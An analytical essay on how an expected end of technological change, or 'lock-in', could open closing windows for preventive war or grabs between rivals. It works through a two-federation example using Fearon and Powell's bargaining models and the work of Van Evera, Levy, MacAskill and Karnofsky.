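# Closing windows of opportunity and preventive grabs before a permanent freeze of power

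## What a permanent freeze of power means, and what a closing window is

In international relations, a window of opportunity is a period in which a state can still win by force something that it expects to be unable to win later. Political scientists use the idea to explain why declining states sometimes start wars, and they have nearly always applied it to rivals whose relative strength keeps changing. More recently, other writers, mostly philosophers and researchers on the long-term future, have considered the possibility that these changes will one day end. If technology stops advancing, the ranking of the powers at that moment may last as long as the powers themselves. Rivals who see this coming might have strong reasons to attack each other, or to seize whatever they can, while their standing can still change.

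Suppose two federations, North and South, divide a continent. North holds 60 per cent of the land and South 40 per cent, but today their armies are equally strong. Engineers on both sides agree that about ten years' worth of useful invention remains, and that North will gain more from it, ending the ten years with 80 per cent of the military strength to South's 20 per cent. Nobody expects the balance to change after that. South's leaders have to decide what to do with the few years in which they are still a match for North, and North's leaders have to guess what South will decide.

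How worried South should be also depends on what a strong army will be able to do to a weak one once invention has ended. The figures don't include this.

### Technological maturity and lock-in

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which people or their machines have invented essentially everything possible. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. He expects technological maturity to remove one of the main sources of political upheaval, because new technologies have often broken up existing power structures and no new ones would be left to invent. He thinks the effect would begin before then, because technological change should slow as fewer possible inventions remain. He also expects rulers at maturity to have very capable AI advisers,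 which would help them avoid many of the blunders and natural disasters that brought down earlier regimes.

The obvious objection to expecting a permanent freeze is that history has been in flux for as long as anyone has recorded it. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks past flux proves future flux, but it gives no reason to expect a standstill. Any such reason has to come from the particular causes of change, and technology is only one of these.

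Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), lists several others: the ageing and death of rulers, the replacement of one generation by the next, the limits on what any government can monitor, natural events, and many governments' wish to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of them. He is much less sure that it would weaken military competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. He concedes that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his argument.

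So technological maturity does not by itself bring about a permanent freeze, meaning a lasting end to changes in the relative standing of rival parties, because alliances could still shift after invention ends. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999), the source of much of this field's vocabulary, distinguishes shifts of power that begin inside a state, through economic growth or a military build-up, from shifts that begin outside it, when allies come and go. If North is a league of five equally strong provinces and two of them change sides, its share of the continent's strength falls from 80 to 48 per cent. Predicting a permanent freeze therefore means predicting both that invention will end and that political alignments will settle.

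Writers on the long-term future more often use the broader term "lock-in". MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain at all likely afterwards. This definition concerns what an observer could predict, so a locked-in society can still change. A society that swings forever between boom and bust could count as locked in, as long as the swings were all that anyone could expect from it.

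Lock-in can happen well before the freeze, so rivals may run out of time earlier than they expect. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for ten years, then uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the example, North may not need its full 80 per cent. If North can use a smaller lead in year four to protect and extend its position, South's time runs out then, whatever the engineers say about year ten.

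### Frozen power and frozen holdings

Under defence dominance, holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them, so even a weak party can keep what it has. Earlier periods of defence dominance did not last. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them. MacAskill argues that at technological maturity, nobody will find new ways to overcome defences. If defence is ahead at that point, it can stay ahead indefinitely, and the initial division of resources matters enormously.

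The same reasoning works in the other direction, though MacAskill does not dwell on it. If attack has the advantage over defense when invention ends, no new technology will help the defender either.

A permanent freeze can therefore take two quite different forms. Under *frozen power*, relative strength stays constant but the stronger party can still coerce the weaker. Under *frozen holdings*, defence is so strong that each party keeps whatever it holds when the freeze begins. Suppose, as a crude rule, that wherever coercion works the land ends up divided in proportion to military strength. The prospects of the two federations then look like this:

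| Share, per cent | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Land today | 60 | 40 |
| Military strength when the freeze begins | 80 | 20 |
| Land under frozen power | 80 | 20 |
| Land under frozen holdings | 60 | 40 |

South has good reason to fear frozen power, because it would lose half its land and could never expect to recover it. Frozen holdings would be a relief to South, which would keep its 40 per cent for good despite its weak army. In that case, the danger to South comes in the last years before the freeze, when North is already much stronger and the defences are not yet good enough.

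North's position is nearly the reverse. If power is frozen, North can wait, since its superiority will be just as useful in a thousand years. If holdings are frozen, that superiority becomes useless on a known date, and North has to take anything it wants from South's 40 per cent before then. Which federation has a motive to start a war therefore depends largely on whether the freeze applies to power or to holdings. A *grab* is a seizure of this sort, in which a party takes resources, owned or unowned, before a freeze makes ownership permanent. The resources most often discussed are other star systems, which MacAskill thinks their first owners might be able to hold indefinitely.

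Karnofsky suggests three ways military competition might end, and they fit the same division. Whoever first develops AI that can automate scientific research might gain such a lead that power consolidates in one place, leaving no rivals whose holdings could be frozen. The major powers might negotiate a division of the galaxy and commit themselves not to encroach on each other. Or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. A treaty or a defensive advantage would freeze each power's holdings, though a treaty would do so only as long as somebody could enforce it. Karnofsky also allows for mixtures, such as a world where attack remains possible but looks too risky for anyone to try.

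Frozen power looks the less stable of the two forms. Van Evera calls resources "cumulative" when controlling them helps a state protect or acquire others. If land is cumulative, North's first gains at South's expense would push its strength above 80 per cent, which would let it demand more land, until it held the whole continent. Strength can stay constant under coercion only if conquest adds little to it, or if the stronger party settles for concessions that do not make it stronger. South's leaders would be rash to count on either, so for them the 20 per cent in the table is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

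### Windows of opportunity and of vulnerability

Van Evera hypothesises that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. He defines a window as a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. It is a window of *opportunity* if the state is losing its chance to attack others successfully, and a window of *vulnerability* if it is becoming more exposed to attack. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once. Windows also differ in length. In 1914 Germany had a window of about three years, because Russia planned to complete a large military build-up by 1917. Germany also had a window of a few weeks within that period, because its troops could mobilise a month faster than Russia's.

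Read literally, the hypothesis implies that a permanent freeze is good, because if relative power never fluctuates, there are no windows and the reasons for war that they create disappear. Under the theory, any danger from a freeze must arise before it begins, and must come from the fact that no further fluctuation will follow the last one.

Van Evera's definition of a window, which depends on declining strength, clearly fits South under frozen power. South's strength is about to fall from 50 per cent to 20, so it faces a window of vulnerability and, while the armies are still equal, a window of opportunity. The definition does not quite cover North under frozen holdings, because North's relative strength is rising but it stands to lose the use of that strength. The wider term *closing window* means a period, which a party expects to end, in which that party can still gain by force or seizure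 what it could not gain later.

The size of such a window depends on how easy conquest is while it is open. In *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), a set of lecture notes, Van Evera points out that where conquest is easy, a state with a small advantage in forces gains a lot of territory, and one with a small disadvantage can lose as much. Declining states are then even more anxious to strike while they have the advantage.

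### Prevention, preemption and opportunism

Only some early attacks are responses to a closing window. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), defines preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses force to stop a shift in the balance of power that would leave it weaker against a rival. The attacker fears that its decline relative to a rising adversary will bring less bargaining leverage, growing demands from the other side, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. The immediate dispute is secondary. Even a limited shift that doesn't let the adversary fully overtake the attacker can be enough if it carries the adversary across an important threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Levy interprets Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor this way.

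Levy defines prevention narrowly because he thinks broader definitions put too many different causes under one name. Other scholars count any action against a grave future threat as preventive, including a threat to a state's prestige or to international order. Levy also prefers to call prevention a strategy or a motive instead of a kind of war, because most wars have several causes. He says he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war, which is a reason for caution about arguments that a coming freeze alone would lead to war.

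A preemptive attacker, by contrast, believes that the other side is about to strike and that whoever strikes first will have an advantage. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Israeli officials feared an imminent Arab attack, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told his colleagues that the first shot would decide which side suffered the heavier casualties. According to Levy, preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants war in the short term because it expects a worse one later.

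Plain opportunism requires neither fear, since the attacker strikes because an attack now looks profitable. Van Evera classes China's November 1950 offensive against American forces in Korea as opportunism, because Mao saw that General MacArthur's hurried advance had left them strung out along mountain roads and open to surprise.

Scholars draw these distinctions differently. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, calls an attack preemptive if it forestalls an immediate threat and preventive if it forestalls a more distant one. By his definition, China's offensive was preemptive. Van Evera objects that classifying attacks by timing hides the motive, and that the motive determines the remedy. Better early warning can calm two states that fear a surprise attack, but it does nothing for a state that knows it will be weaker in three years. Likewise, more satellite surveillance would not close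 South's window.

When striking first brings an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. A coming shift of power gives only the declining side a reason to hurry, while the rising side would rather put war off. This should make closing windows less dangerous than they sound, because one side is always trying to keep the peace for the time being. Still, if generals in North, the rising side, realize that South has a reason to attack preventively, and they also think striking first is a large advantage, they may attack preemptively.

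In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy distinguishes the preventive motive from other reasons for fighting early. Its strength depends on several expectations, including how fast the state will decline, how inferior it will end up, and how likely a later war is. Both forms of freeze leave South much inferior, at least on paper, but they differ in how likely a later war is. Under frozen power, South faces a real prospect of later war or blackmail. Frozen holdings would remove the prospect of later war, and with it most of the preventive motive.

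### "Better now than later" and "now or never"

Leaders who argue for an early war tend to claim either that a later war would be worse for them or that the chance to fight on good terms will never return, and people easily confuse the two claims. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, said in 1914 that if war had to break out it was "better now than in one or two years' time". Ten years earlier, Japan's general staff had argued for attacking Russia because if Japan let the favourable moment pass, "it will never come again".

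The chancellor was comparing two chances, both above zero. Suppose South has a 50 per cent chance of winning a disputed province this year and a 40 per cent chance next year. Waiting lowers its chance by ten percentage points, but during that year it might find an ally or rebuild its army, or the dispute might become less heated. Van Evera notes that windows are less dangerous when a declining state can make up for its decline in such ways. Waiting will often be worth the lower chance of winning. In Van Evera's reading, Bethmann-Hollweg himself thought Germany's window too small to justify choosing a war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one to subdue Serbia.

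"Now or never" is a claim that the chance of a second opportunity is zero and will stay at zero. If so, South loses the full 50 points by waiting, and no later ally or rearmament can win them back. In ordinary history the claim is nearly always an exaggeration, because the balance of power tends to shift again. Only a permanent freeze could make it literally true.

Under frozen power, only South is in a now-or-never position, because North can coerce South whenever it likes. If holdings are frozen instead, every party that wants more than it has is in that position.

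The stronger claim, that the chance will never return, shows only that South has more to lose by waiting. It doesn't show that attacking is worthwhile, which people who hear "never" tend to overlook. If the province is worth 10 to South and the chance of winning it is one half, the expected gain is 5. If the war would destroy lives and cities that South values at 8, South does better not to attack, even if it will never get another chance.

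### When a freeze creates a closing window

Three conditions have to hold before a freeze gives anybody a reason to hurry.

At least one side must expect the freeze, because a freeze that surprises everyone changes nobody's behaviour beforehand. Expecting a freeze can change behaviour a great deal even when the expectation is wrong. Van Evera describes windows as common in perception and rare in reality, and quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war amounts to suicide from fear of death. If only South's leaders are convinced that year ten is the end, that is enough to start a war.

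The freeze must also last, or at least the parties must think it will. Levy holds that states are more likely to respond with force to a shift they regard as permanent than to one they regard as temporary. British leaders in the mid-1930s, for example, expected Germany's growing advantage to be temporary, and he treats this expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement. A declining state that expects to recover can concede something now and get it back later. A freeze prevents that recovery, and it need not last forever to do so. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, a ten-year freeze could be enough, provided the leading party uses it to secure the next twenty years.

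Finally, it must still be possible for the sides' relative power to change before the freeze begins. If North already had its 80 per cent today, South's leaders would have much to fear but no window, because an attack now would be as sure to fail as a later one. If defence already dominated today, North would have no window either, because it could not take South's land in year one or in year eleven, though land that nobody yet holds would still be worth racing for.

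## When one last shift of power makes an attack rational

A closing window gives South a reason to hurry only if South has a reason to fight. War would wreck part of the continent the two federations are disputing, so some agreed division of the land should leave both better off than fighting. Anyone who thinks a coming freeze makes an attack rational has to explain why the federations would fail to agree on such a division.

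### Why costly war is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. Suppose the armies are equal and a war would destroy a tenth of everything on the continent. Each federation can then expect half of the remaining nine-tenths from a war, or 45 per cent of what is there now. Both would do better under any treaty that gives each of them more than 45 per cent. Such treaties exist because war is wasteful, even when the attacker expects to gain much more from a war than it would lose. So a state's expectation of gain explains very little about why it went to war, because the other side could have offered it the same gains without fighting.

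Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss such a bargain. They may have private knowledge of their own strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may agree about everything and still face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal better than fighting exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. He also allows that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less persuasive. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that even a throne poses only a commitment problem. Two equally strong princes could toss a coin for it and have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the losses of fighting, but it would be hard to make the loser accept the result.

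Preventive war is also a commitment problem. Fearon complains that earlier writers seldom asked why the rising state doesn't offer concessions to keep the peace while it is weak. He also thinks they misdescribed the declining state's fear. If war is wasteful now, it will be wasteful later, so a bargain will be possible then too. On his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

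### One last shift

In Fearon's model, which Powell restates in a slightly different form, two sides divide a benefit of size 1 in every period, forever. Either side can instead go to war, and the winner takes everything for good. North, the rising side, wins with probability *p* in a first-period war and *p* + *D* in any later war.

Fearon and Powell's model applies unchanged to the end of invention, though they were not writing about it, because the balance of power in it shifts once and then stays fixed.

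War destroys a fraction *d* of the benefit in the period of the war and in every later one. The discount factor *b*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values the next period compared with this one. A benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1 + *b* + *b*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.9, holding the whole continent forever is worth ten times what it yields in one period.

If South attacks in the first period, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and then holds whatever the war has not destroyed. An attack is worth

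(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *b*).

If South waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is that North hands over the entire yield, which is worth 1. From the second period on, North could get an average of (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) a period by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. That leaves South at most 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) a period, and waiting is worth at most

1 + *b*[1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)]/(1 − *b*).

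South attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *b* and collecting the terms that contain 1 − *d* gives the condition

*b*(*p* + *D*) − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

The left side is the rise in North's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted. The right side depends only on how destructive the war is.

Suppose the armies are equal (*p* = 0.5), power will shift by twenty percentage points (*D* = 0.2), and war destroys a tenth of everything (*d* = 0.1). The right side is then about 0.11. If *b* is 0.9, the left side is 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, so South attacks. If *b* is 0.8, the left side is 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06, so South does not attack.

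This calculation assumes that South gets the best peace terms North could be relied on to keep, so if war still looks better to South, more skilful diplomacy would not help. At *b* = 0.9, for example, both federations would prefer a treaty giving South 48 per cent of the land forever to a war, which would bring each the equivalent of 45 per cent. But from the second period North could get 63 per cent by fighting, and it would have no reason to settle for 52. South knows this, so it has no reason to accept the treaty unless something stronger than North's promise enforces it.

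Fearon stresses that the lack of trust comes from the situation, because growing strength would tempt any government in North's place to ask for more. Neither side misunderstands the other, and the distrust does not require North to be aggressive by temperament or South to be paranoid.

### When nearly all the value comes after the freeze

South's decision depended on *b*, and a permanent freeze greatly changes what *b* should be. A fraction 1 − *b* of all the value South cares about falls in the first period, before the shift, and this is the most that North can give South in advance. The table uses the same numbers as before and shows everything as a percentage of the continent's total value, now and later.

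| Discount factor *b* | South's most before the shift | South's most after the shift | Total from waiting | Total from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.0 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 45 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 45 |

As *b* approaches 1, the value to South of anything North can give in advance shrinks to zero. Suppose the freeze begins in ten years and lasts a million, and South's leaders count every year equally. If North gave them the whole continent for those ten years, they would count that as only a hundred-thousandth of what was at stake. The same happens if the years after the freeze begins are far richer than the years before, for instance because people have settled other star systems. So *b* can be close to 1 even if the parties aren't patient in the usual sense, as long as they place nearly all the value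 after the freeze.

For parties like these, the condition for an attack reduces to *D* > *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of everything, any last shift of more than about eleven percentage points makes an attack rational.

Real governments may be much less patient. In the original forecast North ends up with 80 per cent of the military strength, so *D* is 0.3. If the ten years before the freeze count as one long first period, South attacks when *b* is above 0.76. Over ten years, a government that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year has a *b* of 0.74 and stays at peace, while one that discounts by 2 per cent has a *b* of 0.82 and attacks. I doubt that any cabinet knows its discount rate to the nearest percentage point, so the model is a poor guide to what an ordinary government would do. It is a better guide to leaders who care about what happens thousands of years from now. If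 technology ever stops rulers from ageing, as Karnofsky thinks it might, some of them could have selfish reasons to care about that.

### Lasting damage and the chance of ruin

The result for very patient parties depends on treating war damage as permanent. Fearon's original version doesn't. There, war costs South a single sum *C*, measured in periods' worth of the continent's yield, and South attacks if

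*b*(*p* + *D*) − *p* > *C*(1 − *b*)².

With *p* = 0.5, *D* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.99, the left side is 0.19. The right side is only 0.001, even if the war costs South ten full periods of output. Discussing a related model of Fearon's, Powell points out that a one-off cost becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as the parties become more patient. He prefers to model war as destroying a fraction of the benefits, so that fighting stays costly however patient the parties are.

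Both versions describe something real. People rebuild bombed cities within a few decades, and a leader who thinks in millennia could regard that damage as close to nothing. The ordinary losses of war would therefore restrain such leaders less than they restrain anyone else. Damage that nobody can ever repair would still restrain them, most plainly a war that ruins both sides.

A chance of ruin fits into the model as part of *d*. Suppose a war has a chance *r* of leaving nothing for anybody, and otherwise permanently destroys a share *s*. The expected share that survives is (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*), so *d* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). If everything short of ruin can be rebuilt, *s* is close to zero and *d* is about *r*.

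A very patient South facing a shift of twenty points would then attack only if the chance of ruin were below one in six. For the thirty-point shift in the original forecast, the limit is 23 per cent. Even if North were going to become certain of victory, South would not start a war with more than a one-in-three chance of ruining them both. These limits are lower than the size of the shift alone would suggest because a stronger North would also risk ruin by fighting, which weakens its threats and reduces what it can demand.

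The limits are still alarmingly high. Most people would think a government insane if it accepted a 15 per cent chance of universal ruin to avoid a worse peace. The model allows that risk because a government in it values a half chance of the whole continent as highly as half the continent for certain, which would not be true of a party that could be satisfied with a modest share.

### The general condition

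Powell shows that this model is one case of a much wider problem. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream, force destroys some of it, and the share that each could secure changes over time. Call the value of everything there is to divide *B*. Let *M*<sub>N</sub>(*t*) be what North can make sure of by its own efforts from time *t* onwards, which in this model means by fighting, and *M*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) the same for South. Peaceful bargaining is bound to fail if

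*b M*<sub>N</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>N</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>N</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>S</sub>(*t*)].

The left side is the growth in North's power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what would remain if each side took only what it could secure by force today. Bargaining fails when the growth exceeds this surplus, which is what the two sides save by avoiding war. Substituting the values from the two-federation model gives exactly the earlier condition.

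An equivalent form appears in Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, and it is easier to picture. Cancelling *M*<sub>N</sub>(*t*) from both sides leaves

*M*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) + *b M*<sub>N</sub>(*t* + 1) > *B*.

South can secure 45 per cent of the total today. At *b* = 0.9, North can secure 63 per cent of what remains from the next period on, which is worth 56.7 per cent of the total. These shares add up to 101.7 per cent, so no treaty can give both sides what they can secure. At *b* = 0.8 they add up to 95.4 per cent, which leaves 4.6 per cent to bargain over.

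The same condition covers preemption. Suppose that whoever strikes first adds *f* to its chance of winning. A side that negotiates lets the other side strike first, so the odds move against it by 2*f*. Powell finds that bargaining between patient parties breaks down when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If the sides take turns to act, a first-strike advantage and a lasting shift therefore add together, and patient parties fight when *D* + 2*f* > *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 0.1, neither a shift of five points nor a first-strike advantage of four is enough for war by itself. Together they come to thirteen points (five plus twice four), which is enough.

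In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, South doesn't fight at the start even though every concession of land makes North stronger. As long as each small concession moves the balance of power only slightly, North takes the land a slice at a time, and South is always just willing to accept. War comes only if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, makes North's odds of winning jump. How big a jump it takes depends on which side has more bargaining power. Between patient parties, any jump can be enough if the side that wants more makes all the demands, while Powell puts the threshold at *d*/(1 − *d*) if the other side makes them.

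If land is cumulative, frozen power could end with South losing all its territory without a war. South has some protection during this decline because it can fight at any point. If it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of everything, fighting is worth 18 per cent of the continent's remaining value to South, and North cannot push it into a bargain worth less. If South accepts the slow decline, it would take more of this value early and less later.

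### What permanence adds

The model doesn't support the conclusion that South fights because North's superiority will last forever. Suppose North's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent in the second period only, then returns to 50 per cent for good. It seems South could wait out that one bad period.

But during that period North can start a war, and if it wins it keeps everything. So from the second period on it will insist on the equivalent of 63 per cent of everything that remains, just as it did when its advantage was permanent. South's best possible result from waiting is unchanged, and so is the condition for attacking in the first period. If anything, the temporary peak is more dangerous, because North now has a closing window of its own. At *b* = 0.9, South could offer North the whole continent for the second period and credibly promise it at most 55 per cent after that. That offer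 is worth 59.5 per cent to North, less than the 63 per cent a war is worth, so North attacks at its peak.

Powell finds the same pattern in models of domestic conflict, where a brief advantage is enough to start a fight if the winner can lock in its gains. In one model, by Fearon, rebels fight when the government is briefly weak because it will probably be strong again soon and would then take back anything it had conceded. In another, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic slump, when it has less to lose from one, because the poor majority will have no reason to keep taxes low once normal times return.

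This seems to contradict Levy, who argues that states are more willing to use force against a shift they think is permanent. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that one war settles everything. Wars seldom do. For example, France lost Alsace and much of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 but regained them in 1918. Levy's distinction between permanent and temporary shifts holds when defeats can be reversed.

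Suppose we add to the model a one-in-five chance, in every period, of an upheaval that wipes out whatever the sides have won, conceded or destroyed and restarts the contest. What they do now matters only until the upheaval comes, so a party with a discount factor of 0.99 will decide as if it were 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. With the usual numbers, it stays at peace. If a freeze removes the chance of upheaval, the party's effective discount factor returns to 0.99, and it attacks.

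A permanent freeze is therefore dangerous mainly because the winner would keep the spoils. Fearon and Powell assume that war settles a dispute permanently because this keeps the mathematics simple. That assumption has been false for most of history, but a freeze would make it true.

### A freeze with no shift before it

If the balance freezes where it stands today, *D* is zero. The left side of the condition becomes *bp* − *p*, which is never positive and so can never exceed the cost of war. South therefore has no preventive motive, however patient it is and however long the freeze lasts. Powell proves more generally that his condition cannot hold in an environment that never changes.

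The same reasoning applies after the last shift of power. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model. From the second period on, there is no uncertainty and power no longer shifts, and the two states settle their disputes without fighting.

States can have a motive for war even when the balance of power never shifts. Keeping an army large enough to deter the neighbours costs money every year, while a victorious war might make the army unnecessary. Powell shows that if both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy less than the two sides together spend on deterring each other. For example, if North and South are this patient and each spend 6 per cent of the continent's output on arms, at least one of them will want to fight a war that would destroy 10 per cent.

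He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union would either "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he was troubled by having to pay for it without end.

Under frozen power the payments might never end, since no new invention would ever make defence cheap. But this motive doesn't close any window, because South's prospects in a war would be the same in year five hundred as in year one. South would only have paid for five hundred years of soldiers. The motive mostly disappears under frozen holdings, because defence is already cheap.

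### Slow shifts

Over ten years of invention, North's chance of winning would more plausibly climb from 50 to 80 per cent by about three points a year than in a single jump. Three points is well short of the eleven needed for war. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell recalls using this kind of comparison to suggest that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars this way, although he concedes that it is very hard to find realistic numbers for such a simple model.

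Slow shifts are less safe than this suggests. Colin Krainin (2015) derives a condition for war which implies that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist long enough, and that when a shift causes war, the war may come only after a delay.

Comparing the two sides' claims over one year and over ten shows how this can happen. Suppose South discounts the future by 2 per cent a year and can secure 45 per cent of everything by fighting today. By fighting next year, North could secure the equivalent of about 47 per cent. The two claims total about 92 per cent, so a peaceful division can satisfy both. But suppose North accepts nothing for ten years and then fights with an 80 per cent chance of winning. That is worth almost 59 per cent of the total after discounting, which leaves South at most about 41 per cent from lasting peace. South does better to fight today for 45 per cent.

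South has reason to delay its attack if the shift starts slowly. Suppose all of North's gains will come between the fifth year and the tenth. An attack in the fifth year is as likely to succeed as an attack today, and by waiting South postpones the damage and collects five years of concessions. Peace in the early years would therefore not show that South had decided against war.

### When nobody knows which side will gain

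So far both federations have known that North will come out ahead. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) drops this assumption. In its model, either of two states may acquire a new military technology by chance in any period, and the balance of power depends on which of them has it. The basic version has only one such technology, so it too describes a last shift followed by a freeze, but the date and direction of the shift are uncertain. Once both states have the technology, war no longer occurs.

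The state that gets the technology first now has something to lose, because its rival may catch up. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology and a 50 per cent chance once its rival has it too, and that each side would lose 5 per cent of the total in every later period if they fought. By Bas and Coe's condition, a leader with a discount factor of 0.9 attacks if its rival has more than about a 14 per cent chance per period of catching up. For a more patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.99, a chance of 1.3 per cent is enough, so it would attack even when its rival is unlikely to catch up soon.

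Bas and Coe apply this to the Maori tribes of northern New Zealand, who acquired European muskets in the early nineteenth century and attacked tribes that had none. The northern tribes could expect European ships to reach their neighbours before long. But when a rival's chance of catching up rises over time, the leader may prefer to wait until the rival is close to success, and the rival may succeed sooner than expected. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic test by about 1953, but it came in 1949. Bas and Coe suggest that this helps explain why the United States never attacked, although they acknowledge that the expected cost of a war, or moral objections to one, would explain it too.

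Before either side has the technology, the decision to attack depends on the *expected* shift in power. If both sides are equally likely to get the technology first and would gain equally from it, each side's risk of losing the race is offset by its chance of winning, so the expected shift is zero and neither attacks. Now suppose that North has a 30 per cent chance per period of getting the technology and South has only a 10 per cent chance. The expected shift against South is then six percentage points per period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the same war costs as before, South attacks at once.

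Part of South's motive in that example is fear of a later war, because a lead for either side would provoke an attack. If South could count on peace after the invention, and on keeping the gains from avoiding war, the same six points would not be enough to make it fight. Fearon's declining state did not need to fear a later war, since its rival only grew stronger. Levy's older view, that such fears drive preventive war, is right when the advantage can pass back and forth.

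A freeze, then, gives South a strong preventive motive only if somebody knows roughly what remains to be invented and whom it will favour. Bas and Coe argue that states which cannot foresee the next technology have little reason to attack over it, since most new technologies hardly affect the balance between two rivals. South's engineers claimed to know that the last ten years of invention would favour North. If they could say only that ten years remained, South's leaders would know that their window was closing but not whether they would lose by it.

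## When a freeze makes promises easier to keep

In the models so far, South goes to war because it cannot trust North to honour a treaty once North has grown stronger. If a freeze made holdings permanent, North could not use its later strength to take back what it had handed over beforehand. The permanence that gives South a reason to hurry could therefore also make a settlement unusually reliable, which is the main objection to the fear of a last war.

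### A transfer that nobody can reverse

Suppose South still holds 40 per cent of the land but is now the stronger of the two, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. War would again destroy a tenth of everything. Fighting is worth 54 per cent of the continent to South (0.6 × 0.9) and 36 per cent to North (0.4 × 0.9). South has an obvious motive for a grab, because a war now would bring it, on average, 14 points more than it has, and it will never get another chance.

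North can remove that motive by giving land away. Handing over 14 percentage points gives South as much as it could expect from a war, and handing over 24 leaves North with the 36 per cent that it could expect from one. Any transfer between 14 and 24 points therefore leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. This ten-point range equals the tenth of the continent that a war would destroy.

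When holdings freeze, North and South don't need to commit to a future division, because the division on the last day before the freeze is permanent. North cannot take the land back and South cannot ask for more, so neither has to rely on the other's good faith.

North has to hand over the land before the freeze. If it instead promised South a share of every future harvest, South could not enforce the promise once the defences were complete, and North would have no reason to keep it. A freeze protects land that has already changed hands, but it makes a promise of later payment worth less than it would be in ordinary times.

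The freeze also gives no protection before it begins. Suppose South is ahead today, but North will have an 80 per cent chance of winning in the last year when conquest is possible. North could then demand 72 per cent of the continent, whatever the two had agreed earlier. South can foresee this, so it has good reason to fight now. With these figures, a deal made today is safe for a patient South only if North's chance of winning rises by no more than about eleven percentage points before the freeze. The objection is therefore strongest if defence becomes dominant suddenly, or if the balance of power has already settled by then.

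### When the stronger side can reopen the deal

Once power is frozen, a transfer lasts only as long as it suits whoever ends up stronger. If North hands over 20 points and the last inventions then raise its chance of winning from 40 to 80 per cent, the transfer will last only as long as it suits North.

| Share of land, per cent | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 60 |
| Expected from a war today | 54 | 36 |
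| After a transfer of 20 points | 60 | 40 |
| After the freeze, with frozen holdings | 60 | 40 |
| After the freeze, with frozen power | 28 at most | 72 at least |

If South cares mostly about the years after the freeze, it will compare 54 with 28 and attack. A larger transfer would not help, because North could take that back too. But if North's chance of winning stayed at 40 per cent, the transfer would be safe even with power frozen, because South's army would protect it.

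### Trading land that makes its owner stronger

So far the example has treated land only as something the federations enjoy. Land also feeds soldiers and supplies factories, so giving South 20 points would make South stronger. If each point of land added one point to South's chance of winning a war, that chance would rise to 80 per cent. War would then be worth 72 per cent of the continent to South, and South would soon demand at least another 12 points.

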